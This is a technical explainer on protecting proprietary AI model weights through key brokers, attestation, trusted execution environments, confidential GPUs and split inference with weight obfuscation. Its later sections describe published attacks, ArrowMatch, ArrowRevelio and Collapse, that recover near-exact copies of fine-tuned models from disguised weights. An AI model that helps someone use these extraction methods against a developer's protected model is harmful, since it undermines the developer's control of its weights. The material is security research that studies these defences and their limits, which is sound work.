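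Zhang and colleagues argue that AttestLLM would be hard to forge, but they don't test this experimentally. A forger would need the encrypted matrices and bits, and would have to find the layers that the system has shuffled in memory. The argument is plausible for a reseller, but less so for an intruder who controls the operating system. Such an intruder might present the approved layers for checking while running a different model. The hypervisor watches the model's memory to prevent this, but Zhang and colleagues assume that the operating system is trustworthy and reports accurately on that memory. Most of the designs for hiding weights assume that the operating system can't be trusted. AttestLLM also leaves the weights readable in the normal world, so it does not stop anyone from copying them.

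### One camera over its lifetime

Suppose the weld camera arrives at a factory with no internet connection. If it worked like Core ML, it could not load its model, because the first load has to fetch a key. According to the answer in *CoreML encrypted model key with limited network access*, the load then returns an error, which the app should explain to the user. This would delay production at the factory, whereas it is only a nuisance in a phone app. The developer can avoid the problem by packaging the camera's wrapped key with the model, which Moran and colleagues' manifests allow.

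An offline camera can't detect which updates it has missed. If it left the warehouse with version 5 and the current version is 7, its counter will still let it install version 6, which has faults. The remedy Moran and colleagues suggest depends on the attacker. If an outsider is sending the old version, the camera can show that version's expiry date and ask the user to confirm. If the user is the attacker, the camera needs something like a trusted time server, which it can't reach from this factory.

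A year later the factory has a connection, and the maker repairs a security flaw in the camera's operating system. The update changes the software's measurement, so a TPM or key broker that accepts only the old one will withhold the model key, just as the changed boot menu locked Li, Ma and Yan out of their adapter. To avoid this, the developer first signs a manifest that accepts both measurements. The camera installs the new software but keeps a copy of the old. Once the model runs properly, the camera raises its counter and the developer removes the old measurement from the approved list. If the developer forgot to remove it, an attacker could reinstall the flawed system and still obtain the key. If the camera raised its counter too early and the new software then failed to start, the camera could not go back to the old copy.

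Then the camera's security chip fails. The encrypted weights are intact, but the counter and the private key that opened the weights are lost. A repairer can fit a new chip, but only the developer can authorise it. With wrapped keys, the developer only has to wrap the model key again for the new chip. The new counter has to start at the current version, or someone could bring back version 6 by changing the chip. The developer also has to rely on the factory's report that the old chip has failed, and a customer could falsely report the same fault to run a second camera without paying. The developer can limit the loss by refusing the old chip any further keys.

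Finally, the factory stops paying and the developer withdraws permission. Under WCM, the software has to renew its permission at set intervals, so the developer's broker can refuse the next renewal. When the permission lapses, the software must stop answering requests and wipe its key. Siddique, writing for the Agentic AI Foundation, warns that whoever deploys WCM has to connect these rules to the program that serves the model and give it a suitable clock. If the factory could stop the clock, the permission would never run out. He also notes that a Python program can record that it has wiped a key without clearing the memory. The program would also have to clear the decrypted weights, because they work without the key.

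### How long should a permission last?

Suppose each permission lasts for a time $T$ and the device renews it every $R$. When a thief takes the device or the network fails, the current permission has between $T - R$ and $T$ left. If the developer shortens this remaining time to limit a thief's use of the model, honest customers also lose access sooner during a network outage.

| Permission lasts | Device renews every | Longest use after theft or withdrawal | Outage the device always survives |
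|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 10 minutes | 1 hour | 50 minutes |
| 24 hours | 1 hour | 24 hours | 23 hours |
| 30 days | 1 day | 30 days | 29 days |

If a broker fails for longer than $T$, no customer can run the model. A failure of Apple's key server apparently stopped some apps this way in July 2025. Core ML stores keys on the device, which should protect most customers from such an outage, but a stolen phone can presumably keep loading the model for as long as it has the key.

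Short-lived permissions limit how long a thief can use the model on a stolen device. They do little against a thief who can extract the weights, because extraction may take less than an hour and refusing to renew the permission can't undo it. They also don't reliably prevent attacks that work by querying the model. At ten queries a second, a camera would answer the roughly 123,000 queries used to attack HPNN's lock on ResNet-18 in about three and a half hours.

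Oesch and colleagues warn that shutting down a healthy drone or a heart monitor can do as much harm as an attack. An attacker could exploit the protection to disable a device by triggering a false alarm or cutting its connection. They want developers to decide in advance what a device may keep doing while nobody can verify it, and they list this as an open problem in the field. It would be sensible to let the weld camera keep running its current model for some weeks but refuse it new models and keys. A heart monitor should probably keep working indefinitely, even if that means losing control of the model. For a rented language model on a connected server, a day seems long enough.

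### The owner's side

The factory owns the camera but controls little of this. If the developer closes its broker or goes out of business, the camera stops working when its last permission expires. People who bought music and films online have already lost access to them in this way. Moran and colleagues advise that the last firmware for a discontinued product should have no expiry date. A model's developer could likewise issue a final permission that never expires, though a bankrupt company may never do so.

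Repair and inspection also become harder. An independent workshop can replace the security chip but can't enrol the new one. The factory can't examine the weights to learn why the model fails on a new alloy, or retrain it. It also can't check the weights for a hidden trigger, and Oesch and colleagues point out that signature checks will accept a model that its own developer shipped with one. They suggest regularly testing devices with inputs whose correct answers are known, but a limited set of tests can miss the trigger.

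Moran and colleagues classify a change that the owner has not approved as a security threat, such as an update that removes a feature on which the owner has built a safety system. They propose letting a device require two signatures, one from the update's author and one from the owner. That would give the factory a veto over version 8, but it would not help when a developer withdraws permission, because the developer can decline a renewal without anyone's signature.

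People have argued about this for more than twenty years in the debate over trusted computing, which means building computers with a private key that the owner can't read. Richard Stallman, the free-software campaigner, called it "treacherous computing". The Cambridge cryptographer Ross Anderson argued that it would give great power to whoever controlled the keys. In one of his examples, a word processor encrypts documents so that rival programs can't open them. A law firm that wants to change programs then needs permission from perhaps a thousand clients who sent it documents.

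Defenders reply that the same hardware protects owners, for instance by keeping out malicious software and guarding their disk encryption keys. Some critics proposed an "owner override", which would let someone physically at the machine make it sign any report they choose. The members of the Trusted Computing Group, the industry body behind the technology, refused, arguing that nobody else could rely on the reports if owners could forge them. That argument is hard to answer for encrypted models, because a factory with an override could falsely report that it was running approved software, collect the model key and read the weights.

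Whether customers should accept such devices is still an open question despite the override's failure. A developer can fairly say that it would not ship the weights at all without this protection, and that the factory would then have to send its pictures to the developer's data centre, where the factory would have even less control. This argument is more convincing for a rented model on a general-purpose server than for a camera that is useless without its model. It also matters whether the owner can install a different model. Core ML's encryption keeps a phone's owner from reading one app's model, but the owner can still run any other model on the phone. A camera with AttestLLM would reset itself if the factory loaded a model it had trained on its own welds.

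## What does it cost to run the whole model inside protected hardware?

A device with the right key and model version must still run the model without exposing the weights to the normal world. The most direct way is to run the whole model inside the TEE and release only the answer. On a recent server with suitable software, this reduces speed by a few percent. On phones, it is still a research project because phone makers built their TEEs for small jobs such as protecting keys.

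### Why a phone's TEE is too small

OP-TEE is an open-source operating system for the secure side of TrustZone. In 2019, VanNostrand and colleagues found that it limited each trusted application to about 7 MB of memory, while MobileNet-v2, an image classifier designed for phones, needed 630 MB. *An Early Experience with Confidential Computing Architecture for On-Device Model Protection* (Abdollahi, Maheri and colleagues, 2025) puts OP-TEE's memory at 32 MB. Llama-3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, needs about 8 GB at 8 bits per weight, which is 250 times that 32 MB.

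A manufacturer could raise the limit, but nothing else can use the memory that the TEE reserves when the phone starts. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FlexServe*, found that a OnePlus 12 phone with 16 GB of memory was using 8.83 GB immediately after starting. When they permanently reserved 8 GB for the TEE in a test, the throughput of a database running alongside it fell by 43%.

It would be better to give the TEE memory only while the model runs, but TrustZone makes this slow. It can protect only a few regions (eight on typical hardware), and each must be one unbroken stretch of physical memory. Operating systems scatter programs' data across memory in small pages. To free an 8 GB stretch, the system must move every page in it elsewhere and update its records of where each program's data is.

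The TEE also lacks an accelerator. Recent phones have a neural processing unit (NPU), which does a model's arithmetic much faster than the main processor. Manufacturers assign the NPU to the normal world, where photo and camera apps use it, so a model inside the TEE has to run on the main processor.

### An 11.6-second start

*TZ-LLM* measured these costs on an Orange Pi 5 Plus, a small board with a Rockchip processor, 16 GB of memory and an NPU. The researchers, from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, began with a plain design that loads the 8-bit Llama-3-8B into the TEE afresh for each request and runs it on the main processor. Before the model could start on the prompt, the board needed 11.6 seconds:

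| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Start the software, read the model's description and set up the tokenizer | 2.3 seconds |
| Free 8 GB of unbroken memory | up to 4.2 seconds |
| Read 8 GB from storage, at about 2 GB per second | about 4 seconds |
| Decrypt the weights | 0.9 seconds |

Decryption takes the least time, at 8% of the total, so a developer who switches to a weaker cipher or encrypts only some of the layers can save less than a second. Freeing the memory takes more than four times as long as decryption. The other two steps would take about as long for an unprotected model starting from storage.

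Decryption can also slow the model by using processor time that the model needs. On a similar board, Wu and colleagues found that decrypting weights while the model ran lengthened the computation by 18%, from 2.83 to 3.33 seconds. Some phones have circuits that decrypt data as it is read from storage, which would leave the processor free for the model, but their board did not.

The missing accelerator, the NPU, matters far more than any of this. The plain design spent another 164 seconds processing a 512-token prompt (a few paragraphs of text) on the main processor before producing its first word. The NPU does this stage 12.5 times faster, in about 13 seconds.

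### Loading the weights in order

A language model uses its layers in the same order whatever the prompt says, so the TEE knows which weights it will need next. TZ-LLM uses this to load later layers while it computes earlier ones. Each group of weights goes through these steps:

1. The operating system frees a piece of memory next to the region that the TEE already holds. The TEE checks that the two really are adjacent.
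2. The operating system copies the encrypted weights from storage into the new piece, which is still ordinary memory.
3. The TEE extends its protected region over the new piece, which shuts the operating system out.
4. The TEE decrypts the weights where they are, and checks that the operating system has supplied the right ones.
5. The processor and the NPU use the weights, while the earlier steps continue for the layers that follow.

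Copying the weights in before protecting the memory saves a second copy, and the operating system sees only encrypted data.

Without overlap, the user waits for the sum of all the steps. With perfect overlap, the time to the first token, $T$, depends on the busiest part of the device:

$$T \ge \max\big(T_{\text{read}},\; T_{\text{free}} + T_{\text{decrypt}} + T_{\text{CPU}},\; T_{\text{CPU}} + T_{\text{NPU}}\big).$$

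The first term is the time to read the weights from storage. The second is the time for all the main processor's work, including its share of the model's arithmetic, $T_{\text{CPU}}$. The third is the time for the arithmetic alone, which the processor and the NPU must take turns doing. TZ-LLM gets close to this limit by always giving the processor its most urgent task and by splitting the freeing and decryption into pieces small enough to interrupt. In tests with a fifth of the weights already in memory, it took at most about 10% longer than the limit.

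After answering a request, the TEE releases memory from the end of its region, starting with the last layers. This keeps the region contiguous and leaves the first layers in place, so the next request can start computing immediately. The system also stores an encrypted snapshot of the initialized software, which saves most of the 2.3-second setup time.

### Sharing the accelerator

To use the NPU, the TEE needs a driver, the software that controls the device. The existing Rockchip driver and the parts of Linux it relies on total an estimated 60,000 lines of code. Moving them all into the TEE would also bring in their bugs, and handing the NPU back and forth between two complete drivers takes 32 milliseconds each time.

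TZ-LLM splits the NPU driver in two. The normal world keeps the large part, which manages power, clock speed and the queue of waiting jobs. The TEE has about 1,000 lines of code that start a job and receive the result. When the model needs the NPU, the TEE places an empty job in the normal world's queue. When that job's turn comes, the normal driver hands over control. The TEE first blocks the normal world from the NPU's controls, then waits for any running job to finish, and only then lets the NPU reach the protected memory. If it opened the memory first, a hostile job that was still running could copy the weights out.

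The operating system might also try to run the TEE's jobs twice or in the wrong order, which could leak information. To prevent this, the TEE numbers its jobs and rejects any that arrive out of sequence. The operating system can still not run them at all, which stops the model but exposes nothing.

### What TrustZone protection costs

The researchers tested four models with 1.1 to 8 billion parameters on chat, summarising and phone-control tasks.

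| TZ-LLM compared with | Time to first token | Speed of later tokens |
|---|---|---|
| The plain TEE design | 76.1–90.9% shorter | 0.9–23.2% faster |
| An unprotected model, loaded from storage in the same overlapping way | 5.2–28.3% longer | 1.3–4.9% slower |

The second comparison is a fairer measure of how much protection slows the model, since both designs load the weights just in time. The slowdown was 2.5% to 22.3% for prompts of 32 tokens, 22.2% to 55.3% for 128 tokens, and 10.2% to 15.2% for 512 tokens. The device waits for storage when the prompt is short and for the arithmetic when it is long, so the extra work of freeing and decrypting memory mostly fits into that waiting time. At 128 tokens, the main processor is the bottleneck, so the extra work delays the answer.

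An unprotected model that stays in memory starts much sooner than TZ-LLM. Compared with such a model, TZ-LLM reports an overhead of 2.5 to 3.7 times for chat with short prompts, but only 8% to 21% for the longer prompts of the other two tasks. Keeping more layers in the TEE between requests narrows the gap but leaves less memory for other apps.

TZ-LLM is less suited to mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. It can't determine in advance which experts a prompt will need, so it loads them all, including those the answer never uses. The design also doesn't address side-channel or physical attacks. It requires changes to the phone's operating system, TEE and NPU driver, so app developers can't adopt it unless the phone's maker builds it in.

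FlexServe, a later system from some of the same researchers, avoids needing an unbroken stretch of memory. It puts a small monitor underneath the operating system to control the tables that translate memory addresses. The monitor hides a page from the operating system by deleting the page's entry in those tables, so protected pages can be anywhere in memory. Obtaining 8 GB took 0.57 seconds, compared with 6.44 seconds for TrustZone's method on the same board. From a cold start, FlexServe produced the first token 1.85 times faster on average than a TrustZone design that already used overlapped loading and the NPU. The advantage disappeared when no other programs were filling the memory, because there was then little data to move.

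In *TZ-LLM*'s tests, the extra address translation slowed ordinary apps by 2.0% on average and 9.8% at worst, so the system's designers rejected it. FlexServe turns the translation off when no protected model has run for a while. It also assumes a weaker attacker, who may compromise the operating system later but can't have done so when the device starts. That assumption fails on a phone whose owner can install a modified operating system.

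### Arm's newer design

In 2021, Arm announced the Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA), a successor for this kind of work. It runs protected programs in virtual machines called realms. The hardware labels each 4 KB page of memory with the world it belongs to, so a realm can grow page by page without needing an unbroken block of memory. The normal world's software still decides how much memory and processor time a realm gets, but it can't read the realm's contents.

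Abdollahi and colleagues ran eight models in both a realm and an ordinary virtual machine. The models ranged from a 9 MB image classifier to TinyLlama, a language model of about 1.2 GB. The realm executed 17% to 22% more instructions in total. For TinyLlama, the count rose from 81.9 billion to 97.4 billion. Most of the increase comes from interruptions. Whenever a timer goes off, the processor must leave the realm through an extra layer of trusted software, whereas it can switch directly from an ordinary virtual machine to the normal world's manager.

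The researchers had no chip with CCA, so these figures come from Arm's simulator. It counts instructions accurately but doesn't model the delays of a real memory system, so 22% more instructions may not take 22% more time. The researchers call the results a first approximation. Other CCA researchers have the same problem. *OpenCCA*, a 2025 framework for CCA research, reports that scientists often run their designs on older Arm boards with dummy operations in place of the CCA instructions, and that 4 of the 19 papers it examined gave no hardware-based timings.

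The study also used only the main processor. As *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) points out, a realm does not by itself protect the memory of a separate graphics processor. Arm plans to let realms take control of accelerators. Until phones support that, CCA would solve the memory problem but not the larger problem of speed. On a processor like the Orange Pi's, the user would still wait minutes for an answer to a long prompt.

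Realms could save memory by sharing a model that several apps on a device use. *CAEC* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2025) changed CCA's firmware so that two realms can share one copy of a language model after each has checked the other by attestation. This reduced the system's total memory use by 16.6% to 44.4%.

### Servers with protected GPUs

A server's TEE can protect an entire virtual machine, with as much memory as the owner assigns it. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) ran Llama 2 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters inside TEEs on Intel processors and lost less than 10% of the throughput. But the largest models need GPUs to run at a useful speed. NVIDIA introduced a confidential computing mode in its Hopper data-centre GPUs (the H100 and H200) and kept it in the newer Blackwell generation (the B200 and B300). In this mode, the GPU joins the virtual machine's TEE, and all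 data passing between the GPU and the virtual machine is encrypted.

The GPU's arithmetic runs at full speed, because the weights are already decrypted inside it. The costs arise at the connections. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* traces most of the loss on a single B200 to the commands that the main processor sends. Each command took 3.45 microseconds normally and 15.7 in confidential mode. The extra time for each step of generation is therefore roughly

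$$\text{extra time} = \text{number of commands} \times 12\ \text{microseconds}.$$

With vLLM, a popular program for serving language models, one step of a 9-billion-parameter model needed about 185 commands. The formula predicts that this adds 2.2 milliseconds per step, and the measured time rose by 2.28 milliseconds, from 4.51 to 6.79. Encryption used 0.5% of the processor's time. Software can avoid most of this delay by recording a sequence of commands once and replaying it with a single command. In a synthetic test, this reduced the slowdown from 2.41 times to 1.04 times.

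Another delay occurs after each token. Normally the main processor fetches the new token while the GPU computes the next one. In confidential mode, the fetch blocks the program that schedules the work, so the GPU sits idle. Engineers have fixed this in some serving programs by moving the fetch to a separate thread.

Measurements from four groups show that whether a server's software has these changes makes a large difference to performance. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) tested a single rented H100 in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*. Verma and Drean (2026) tested both generations for Tinfoil, a company that sells confidential inference, in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* NVIDIA reports its own figures for the B300 in *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*.

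| GPU | Model | Software adapted to confidential mode? | Throughput lost | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One H100 | Mistral-7B | Not specified | 15% | Wang and colleagues |
| One H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Not specified | 17% | Wang and colleagues |
| One B200 | Qwen3-8B | No | 34–39% | *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* |
| Four B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion parameters) | Yes | 1.5% | *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* |
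| B300 system | Qwen3.5-397B | Yes | 1.0–7.5% | NVIDIA |
| Eight B300s | Kimi K2.6 | No | 30–48% | Verma and Drean |

Wang and colleagues report speed drops of 17.7% and 21.1%, but they divide the difference by the slower, confidential speed. Dividing by normal speed, as in the other rows, gives losses of 15% and 17%. The first token also took 22% longer for the smaller model and 28% longer for the larger one. NVIDIA advertises 98% of normal performance, but the 14 test results it publishes show an average loss of just under 4%.

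The Blackwell figures all come from companies with an interest in confidential computing, and the low ones come from well-prepared systems. Still, three separate teams kept losses to a few percent or less with adapted software, including Verma and Drean, who measured about 1% in their best case. In their worst case, with unadapted vLLM and a single user, the time between tokens on eight B300s more than doubled.

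Unadapted software may lose more performance on a newer GPU. For busy servers, Verma and Drean suggest planning for a loss of about 14% on Hopper, which is close to what Wang and colleagues measured, and 25% to 30% on Blackwell. On Blackwell, confidential mode slows commands more and turns off a feature that lets the switch between the GPUs add up their results. The feature is off because Blackwell encrypts the links between GPUs and keeps readable data from the switch, while Hopper leaves those links in plaintext. For a developer who suspects the server's owner, that protection is worth the larger loss.

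The loss also shrinks as answers get longer. With MiniMax-M2.7 on eight B200 GPUs, it fell from 14.4% for answers of 256 tokens to 1.1% for answers of 2,048. The GPUs exchange much more data while processing the prompt than while generating each token, so the delay from processing the prompt is a smaller share of the total time when the answer is long. Splitting the same model over four GPUs instead of eight roughly halved the loss and kept 94% of the speed.

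Loading the weights is slow in confidential mode, but it happens only when the server starts. Encrypted data reached a B200 at about 10 GB per second in one test and 3.5 GB per second in another, compared with 51.6 normally. At those rates, filling the GPU's 183 GB of memory would take 18 to 52 seconds instead of 3.5 seconds. The delay hardly matters for a model that runs for weeks, but it adds up on a server that keeps switching between models.

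### What is available today

A developer can buy this protection now for servers. NVIDIA offers confidential computing on the RTX PRO 6000, a single card, and on B200 and B300 systems with up to eight GPUs, when paired with Intel or AMD processors that have a suitable trusted execution environment. It also has a protected mode for Hopper servers with several GPUs. Rubin, NVIDIA's next generation, keeps the feature. The first Rubin systems were expected from the third quarter of 2026, according to heise online's *Nvidia aims to become the largest processor provider*.

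CCA is reaching data centres before phones. *RealmEye* (2026) still found no commercial hardware with CCA in August 2026. In a conference talk, *OpenCCA*, Bertschi (2026) listed Microsoft's Cobalt 200 for 2026, NVIDIA's Vera as likely for the same year, and Fujitsu's Monaka for 2027. Microsoft planned to rent out the Cobalt 200 through its own cloud, according to heise online's *Azure Cobalt 200*, so that chip does not help a developer whose customers want the model on their own machines. Arm says Monaka can assign accelerators to realms, which a phone would also need to do to run a protected language model.

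Phones already have TrustZone, but Wu and colleagues report that existing phones leave the NPU outside it, in the normal world. A small classifier can run entirely inside TrustZone if the manufacturer allows it enough memory. TZ-LLM and FlexServe show what a manufacturer could build for a language model, but both exist only as prototypes on development boards.

Laptops offer even less protected hardware. Intel's SGX once gave them a TEE for ordinary programs, but Abdollahi and colleagues note that it is now deprecated on end-user devices. A laptop's TPM can protect a model key, but it is far too small to run the model. Developers who want to ship a large proprietary model to laptops or today's phones must therefore do most of the arithmetic on an untrusted chip and find another way to hide the weights from it.

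## Can an untrusted accelerator do the work without learning the weights?

An accelerator can multiply by disguised weights and leave the TEE to correct the answer. This method, called split inference, suits phones and laptops that have a small TEE and a fast accelerator under the owner's control. It doesn't need the manufacturer's help, unlike TZ-LLM's approach of bringing the accelerator into the TEE. But stopping the owner from removing the disguise has proved hard. Attacks published in 2025 and 2026 recovered near-perfect copies of models from most of the disguises that add little computation, at least where the developer had adapted a public model. Newer designs resist those attacks, but they are slower or largely untested.

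### Disguise, multiply, correct

Most of the arithmetic in a language model consists of multiplying a row of inputs $X$ by a matrix of weights $W$. Take a very small case:

$$X = \begin{bmatrix}1 & 2\end{bmatrix}, \qquad W = \begin{bmatrix}1 & 3\\ 2 & 4\end{bmatrix}, \qquad XW = \begin{bmatrix}5 & 11\end{bmatrix}.$$

Before the model runs, the TEE multiplies the first column of $W$ by 2 and the second by 0.5, then swaps the columns. It keeps these choices secret and gives the accelerator only the result,

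$$\widetilde{W} = \begin{bmatrix}1.5 & 2\\ 2 & 4\end{bmatrix}.$$

The accelerator computes $X\widetilde{W} = [5.5\ \ 10]$. The TEE swaps the two numbers back, divides them by 2 and 0.5, and gets the correct answer, $[5\ \ 11]$.

The TEE avoids more work as the matrix gets larger. For a layer with 4,096 rows and columns, the accelerator does about 16.8 million multiplications per row of input, while the TEE does 4,096 divisions. The TEE also does the small steps between multiplications, such as normalisation.

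Disguising the weights wouldn't protect them if the owner could choose $X$ and see the corrected answer. The inputs $[1\ \ 0]$ and $[0\ \ 1]$ would return $[1\ \ 3]$ and $[2\ \ 4]$, which are the rows of $W$. *Amulet* warns of the same danger inside a network, where each layer's output becomes the next layer's input. Anyone who sees a layer's input and output can solve equations for its weights.

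Slalom, a 2019 design by Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh, introduced the usual remedy. The TEE adds a random row $m$ to the input, and the accelerator multiplies the sum. With $m = [3\ \ 1]$, the accelerator receives $[4\ \ 3]$, and the TEE subtracts the effect of $m$ afterwards:

$$\begin{bmatrix}4 & 3\end{bmatrix}\widetilde{W} - \begin{bmatrix}3 & 1\end{bmatrix}\widetilde{W} = \begin{bmatrix}12 & 20\end{bmatrix} - \begin{bmatrix}6.5 & 10\end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix}5.5 & 10\end{bmatrix}.$$

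Because $m$ doesn't depend on the input, the TEE can compute its effect in advance, while the device is idle. The TEE must use each $m$ only once, since subtracting two inputs with the same mask would cancel the mask.

Slalom was designed to hide a customer's input from a cloud server and to check the server's answers, but its accelerator could read the weights. ShadowNet (2023) adapted the idea to secret weights by shuffling and rescaling the filters of image classifiers. TEESlice (2024) kept small private slices of the network in the TEE and left only public layers to the accelerator. The developer has to retrain the model in this form. In *Amulet*'s tests on CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 classes, retraining raised one classifier's accuracy from 55.6% to 60.1% and lowered another's from 74.7% to 71.5%. *SLIP* (2024) splits the weight matrices mathematically so that a secure machine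 keeps the most sensitive part but does little of the arithmetic.

### Why the disguise has to be weak

The strongest disguise would add a separate random number to every weight. If $R$ is the matrix of random numbers, the accelerator returns $X(W + R)$ and the TEE must subtract $XR$ to get $XW$. But $R$ is as large as $W$, so computing $XR$ takes the TEE as long as computing $XW$ itself, and using the accelerator saves no time. The TEE can't compute $XR$ beforehand either, because $X$ is unknown until somebody uses the model.

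A practical disguise therefore needs a simple structure, so that the TEE can undo it quickly. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* reduces seven published designs to four operations: reordering columns, scaling columns, changing a few individual weights, and adding a low-rank mask. Each column of a low-rank mask is a weighted sum of the same few secret columns. In a rank-one mask, every column is a multiple of one secret column, so the TEE can undo the mask for a 4,096 by 4,096 layer with about 8,000 multiplications.

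Any combination of the four operations simplifies to

$$\widetilde{W} = (W + S + L)\,D\,\Pi,$$

where $S$ changes a few weights, $L$ is the low-rank mask, $D$ scales the columns and $\Pi$ reorders them. Using more of the operations, or using them repeatedly, never leads outside this formula. An attack on the formula is therefore an attack on all seven designs.

### Matching the columns

Each column of weights can be drawn as an arrow from the origin. In the small example, scaling doubles the length of the first arrow, from $(1, 2)$ to $(2, 4)$, and halves the second, from $(3, 4)$ to $(1.5, 2)$, without changing the direction of either. Swapping the columns changes only the order in which the arrows are listed.

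These directions are useful to a thief who has a similar model to compare them with. If the developer fine-tuned a public model, the public model is similar enough, because fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly. The thief can compare every disguised column with every public column by cosine similarity, which is 1 for columns that point in the same direction and 0 for columns at right angles. If the columns have 768 entries, the similarity of two unrelated random columns typically differs from 0 by only about $1/\sqrt{768} \approx 0.04$, so the true match, with a similarity near 1, is easy to find.

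*Game of Arrows* (2025) used this observation to break five widely used disguises. Its attack, ArrowMatch, recovers the order of the columns from their directions, then uses labelled answers from the device to work out their lengths. The paper also proposed a defence, ArrowCloak, which *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail.

ArrowCloak turns the arrows. For a matrix with columns $w_1, \dots, w_n$, the TEE picks random numbers $k_j$ and adds up multiples of all the columns to make one secret column,

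$$v = k_1w_1 + k_2w_2 + \dots + k_nw_n.$$

It then replaces each column with

$$\bar{w}_i = p_i w_i + q_i v$$

and shuffles the results. The numbers $p_i$ and $q_i$ are secret and differ from column to column.

In the small example, let $v = w_1 + w_2 = (4, 6)$, with scales of 2 and 0.5 and mask coefficients of 1 and 2. The columns become $(6, 10)$ and $(9.5, 14)$, and for $X = [1\ \ 2]$ the accelerator returns 26 and 37.5 in shuffled order. The TEE computes $Xv = 16$ and recovers

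$$\frac{26 - 1 \times 16}{2} = 5, \qquad \frac{37.5 - 2 \times 16}{0.5} = 11.$$

The TEE can use the same $Xv$ for every column in the matrix, which keeps its work small. ArrowMatch did little better against this disguise than an attacker who sees only the model's outputs.

### A mask that every column shares

ArrowCloak's weakness is that it moves all the arrows, which represent columns of weights, along the same line $v$. Suppose $v$ is vertical and each arrow is fixed at one end. Moving the tips up or down by different distances changes the arrows' directions, but not their shadows under an overhead lamp. A thief can therefore match the shadows of the disguised columns with those of the public ones. In a space of 768 dimensions, each shadow loses only one dimension.

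The thief has to find $v$ first, and ArrowCloak makes that easy. Because $v$ is a sum of many columns, it is usually much longer than any of them, and it appears in nearly every disguised column. It therefore accounts for most of the variation among them. Liu and colleagues exploited this in an attack called ArrowRevelio, published in August 2026:

1. The thief subtracts the average column from the disguised matrix and applies singular value decomposition, a standard method for finding the directions in which columns vary most. The strongest direction is a close estimate of $v$'s.
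2. The thief removes that direction from both the disguised and the public columns.
3. The thief pairs the disguised columns with the public ones, choosing the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity.
4. For each pair, the thief estimates the scale and the amount of mask, subtracts the mask from the disguised column and divides by the scale.

The public column helps only to estimate the two numbers in the last step. The recovered column comes from the disguised one, so it keeps most of the private changes from fine-tuning.

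The estimate of $v$'s direction was never off by more than 0.032 degrees in the three classifiers where Liu and colleagues measured it. Across six combinations of model and task, the attack matched 99.92% to 100% of the columns correctly. The rebuilt classifiers worked almost as well as the originals:

| Model and task | Original accuracy | Rebuilt accuracy | Same answer as the original |
|---|---|---|---|
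| ViT-B/16, images in 100 classes | 92.37% | 90.78% | 94.39% |
| BERT-base, positive or negative film reviews | 91.63% | 91.86% | 99.54% |
| GPT-2, the same reviews | 90.83% | 91.06% | 97.94% |

A model that marks polyps in medical images agreed with its original on 98.35% of its output. Two image generators matched their originals less closely, producing recognisably similar pictures with different details. The attack needed no queries to the device and no training data, and it took 11.5 seconds on BERT-base.

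*Game of Arrows* had argued that breaking ArrowCloak would be as hard as Learning with Errors (LWE), a problem on which much modern cryptography relies. LWE is the problem of finding secret numbers from many weighted sums of them, each with a small random error. The paper rewrote the thief's task in that form, with the changes from fine-tuning as the errors. Liu and colleagues point out that this proves nothing about how hard the task is. Factoring a 600-digit number is hard and factoring 6 is easy, though both problems have the same form. A proof would have to show that anyone who can break ArrowCloak can also solve LWE.

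The errors are also supposed to be independent of the rest of the problem, and changes from fine-tuning aren't. But more suitable errors would not have made the scheme secure. When Liu and colleagues replaced the fine-tuning changes in one model with properly random ones, the attack still matched 99.9% of the columns.

A developer might try to rescue ArrowCloak by using several secret columns instead of one. Liu and colleagues tested this on BERT-base, where the columns have 768 dimensions:

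| Secret columns in the mask | Columns matched | Same answer as the original | TEE's work, compared with multiplying everything itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 99.54% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 100% | 95.53% | 12.5% |
| 128 | 100% | 90.02% | 25% |
| 256 | 100% | 74.43% | 50% |
| 512 | 99.98% | 48.05% | 100% |

With 512 secret columns, the rebuilt model agrees with the original about half the time, which is chance for a task with two answers. But the TEE then does as much arithmetic to correct the results as it would to run the protected layers itself. With 64 columns, the TEE does an eighth of the full work, and the thief still gets a model nearly as accurate as the original. No setting offers both speed and good protection, though the last column of the table is based on operation counts, so real timings would differ.

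### One attack on many disguises

In September 2026, *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* extended the result to the general formula with an attack called Collapse. Several designs change their secret scales, order and masks every few rounds so that an owner can't study one disguise for long. Collapse exploits these changes by comparing several disguised copies of the same weights.

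It first works out which columns correspond across the copies. Suppose each copy has a mask of rank 2, and the thief takes 32 columns from each of two copies. If both sets come from the same 32 original columns, all 64 are mixtures of those 32 and the $2 + 2$ mask directions. Their rank, the number of independent directions they contain, is then

$$32 + 2 + 2 = 36.$$

Each original column that appears in only one of the two sets raises the rank further. By swapping columns and recalculating the rank, the thief gradually pairs up all the columns in the matrix.

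The thief then compares four copies to separate the low-rank masks from the weights, and uses the public model for the original order of the columns, their approximate lengths and the few weights that the sparse mask changed. Finally, the thief trains the rebuilt model on labelled answers from the device, using at most 1% as much data as the original training set.

The researchers tested Collapse on four models with 86 million to 1.5 billion parameters, in ten combinations of model and task:

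| Design | How it disguises the weights | Average accuracy of the stolen copy |
|---|---|---|
| NNSplitter | Changes a few weights | 90.5% |
| LoRO | Adds a low-rank mask | 90.6% |
| TSQP | Scales columns | 90.5% |
| TransLinkGuard | Reorders columns | 90.6% |
| ArrowCloak | Scales, reorders and adds a rank-one mask | 90.3% |
| General formula | All four operations | 90.0% |
| No disguise | None | 91.1% |
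| Thief without the weights | Not applicable | 62.5% |

The last two rows give the best and worst cases for the thief. "Thief without the weights" means someone who trains the public model on the same small set of answers. Against every disguise in the table, the thief scored within about one percentage point of someone who had the real weights.

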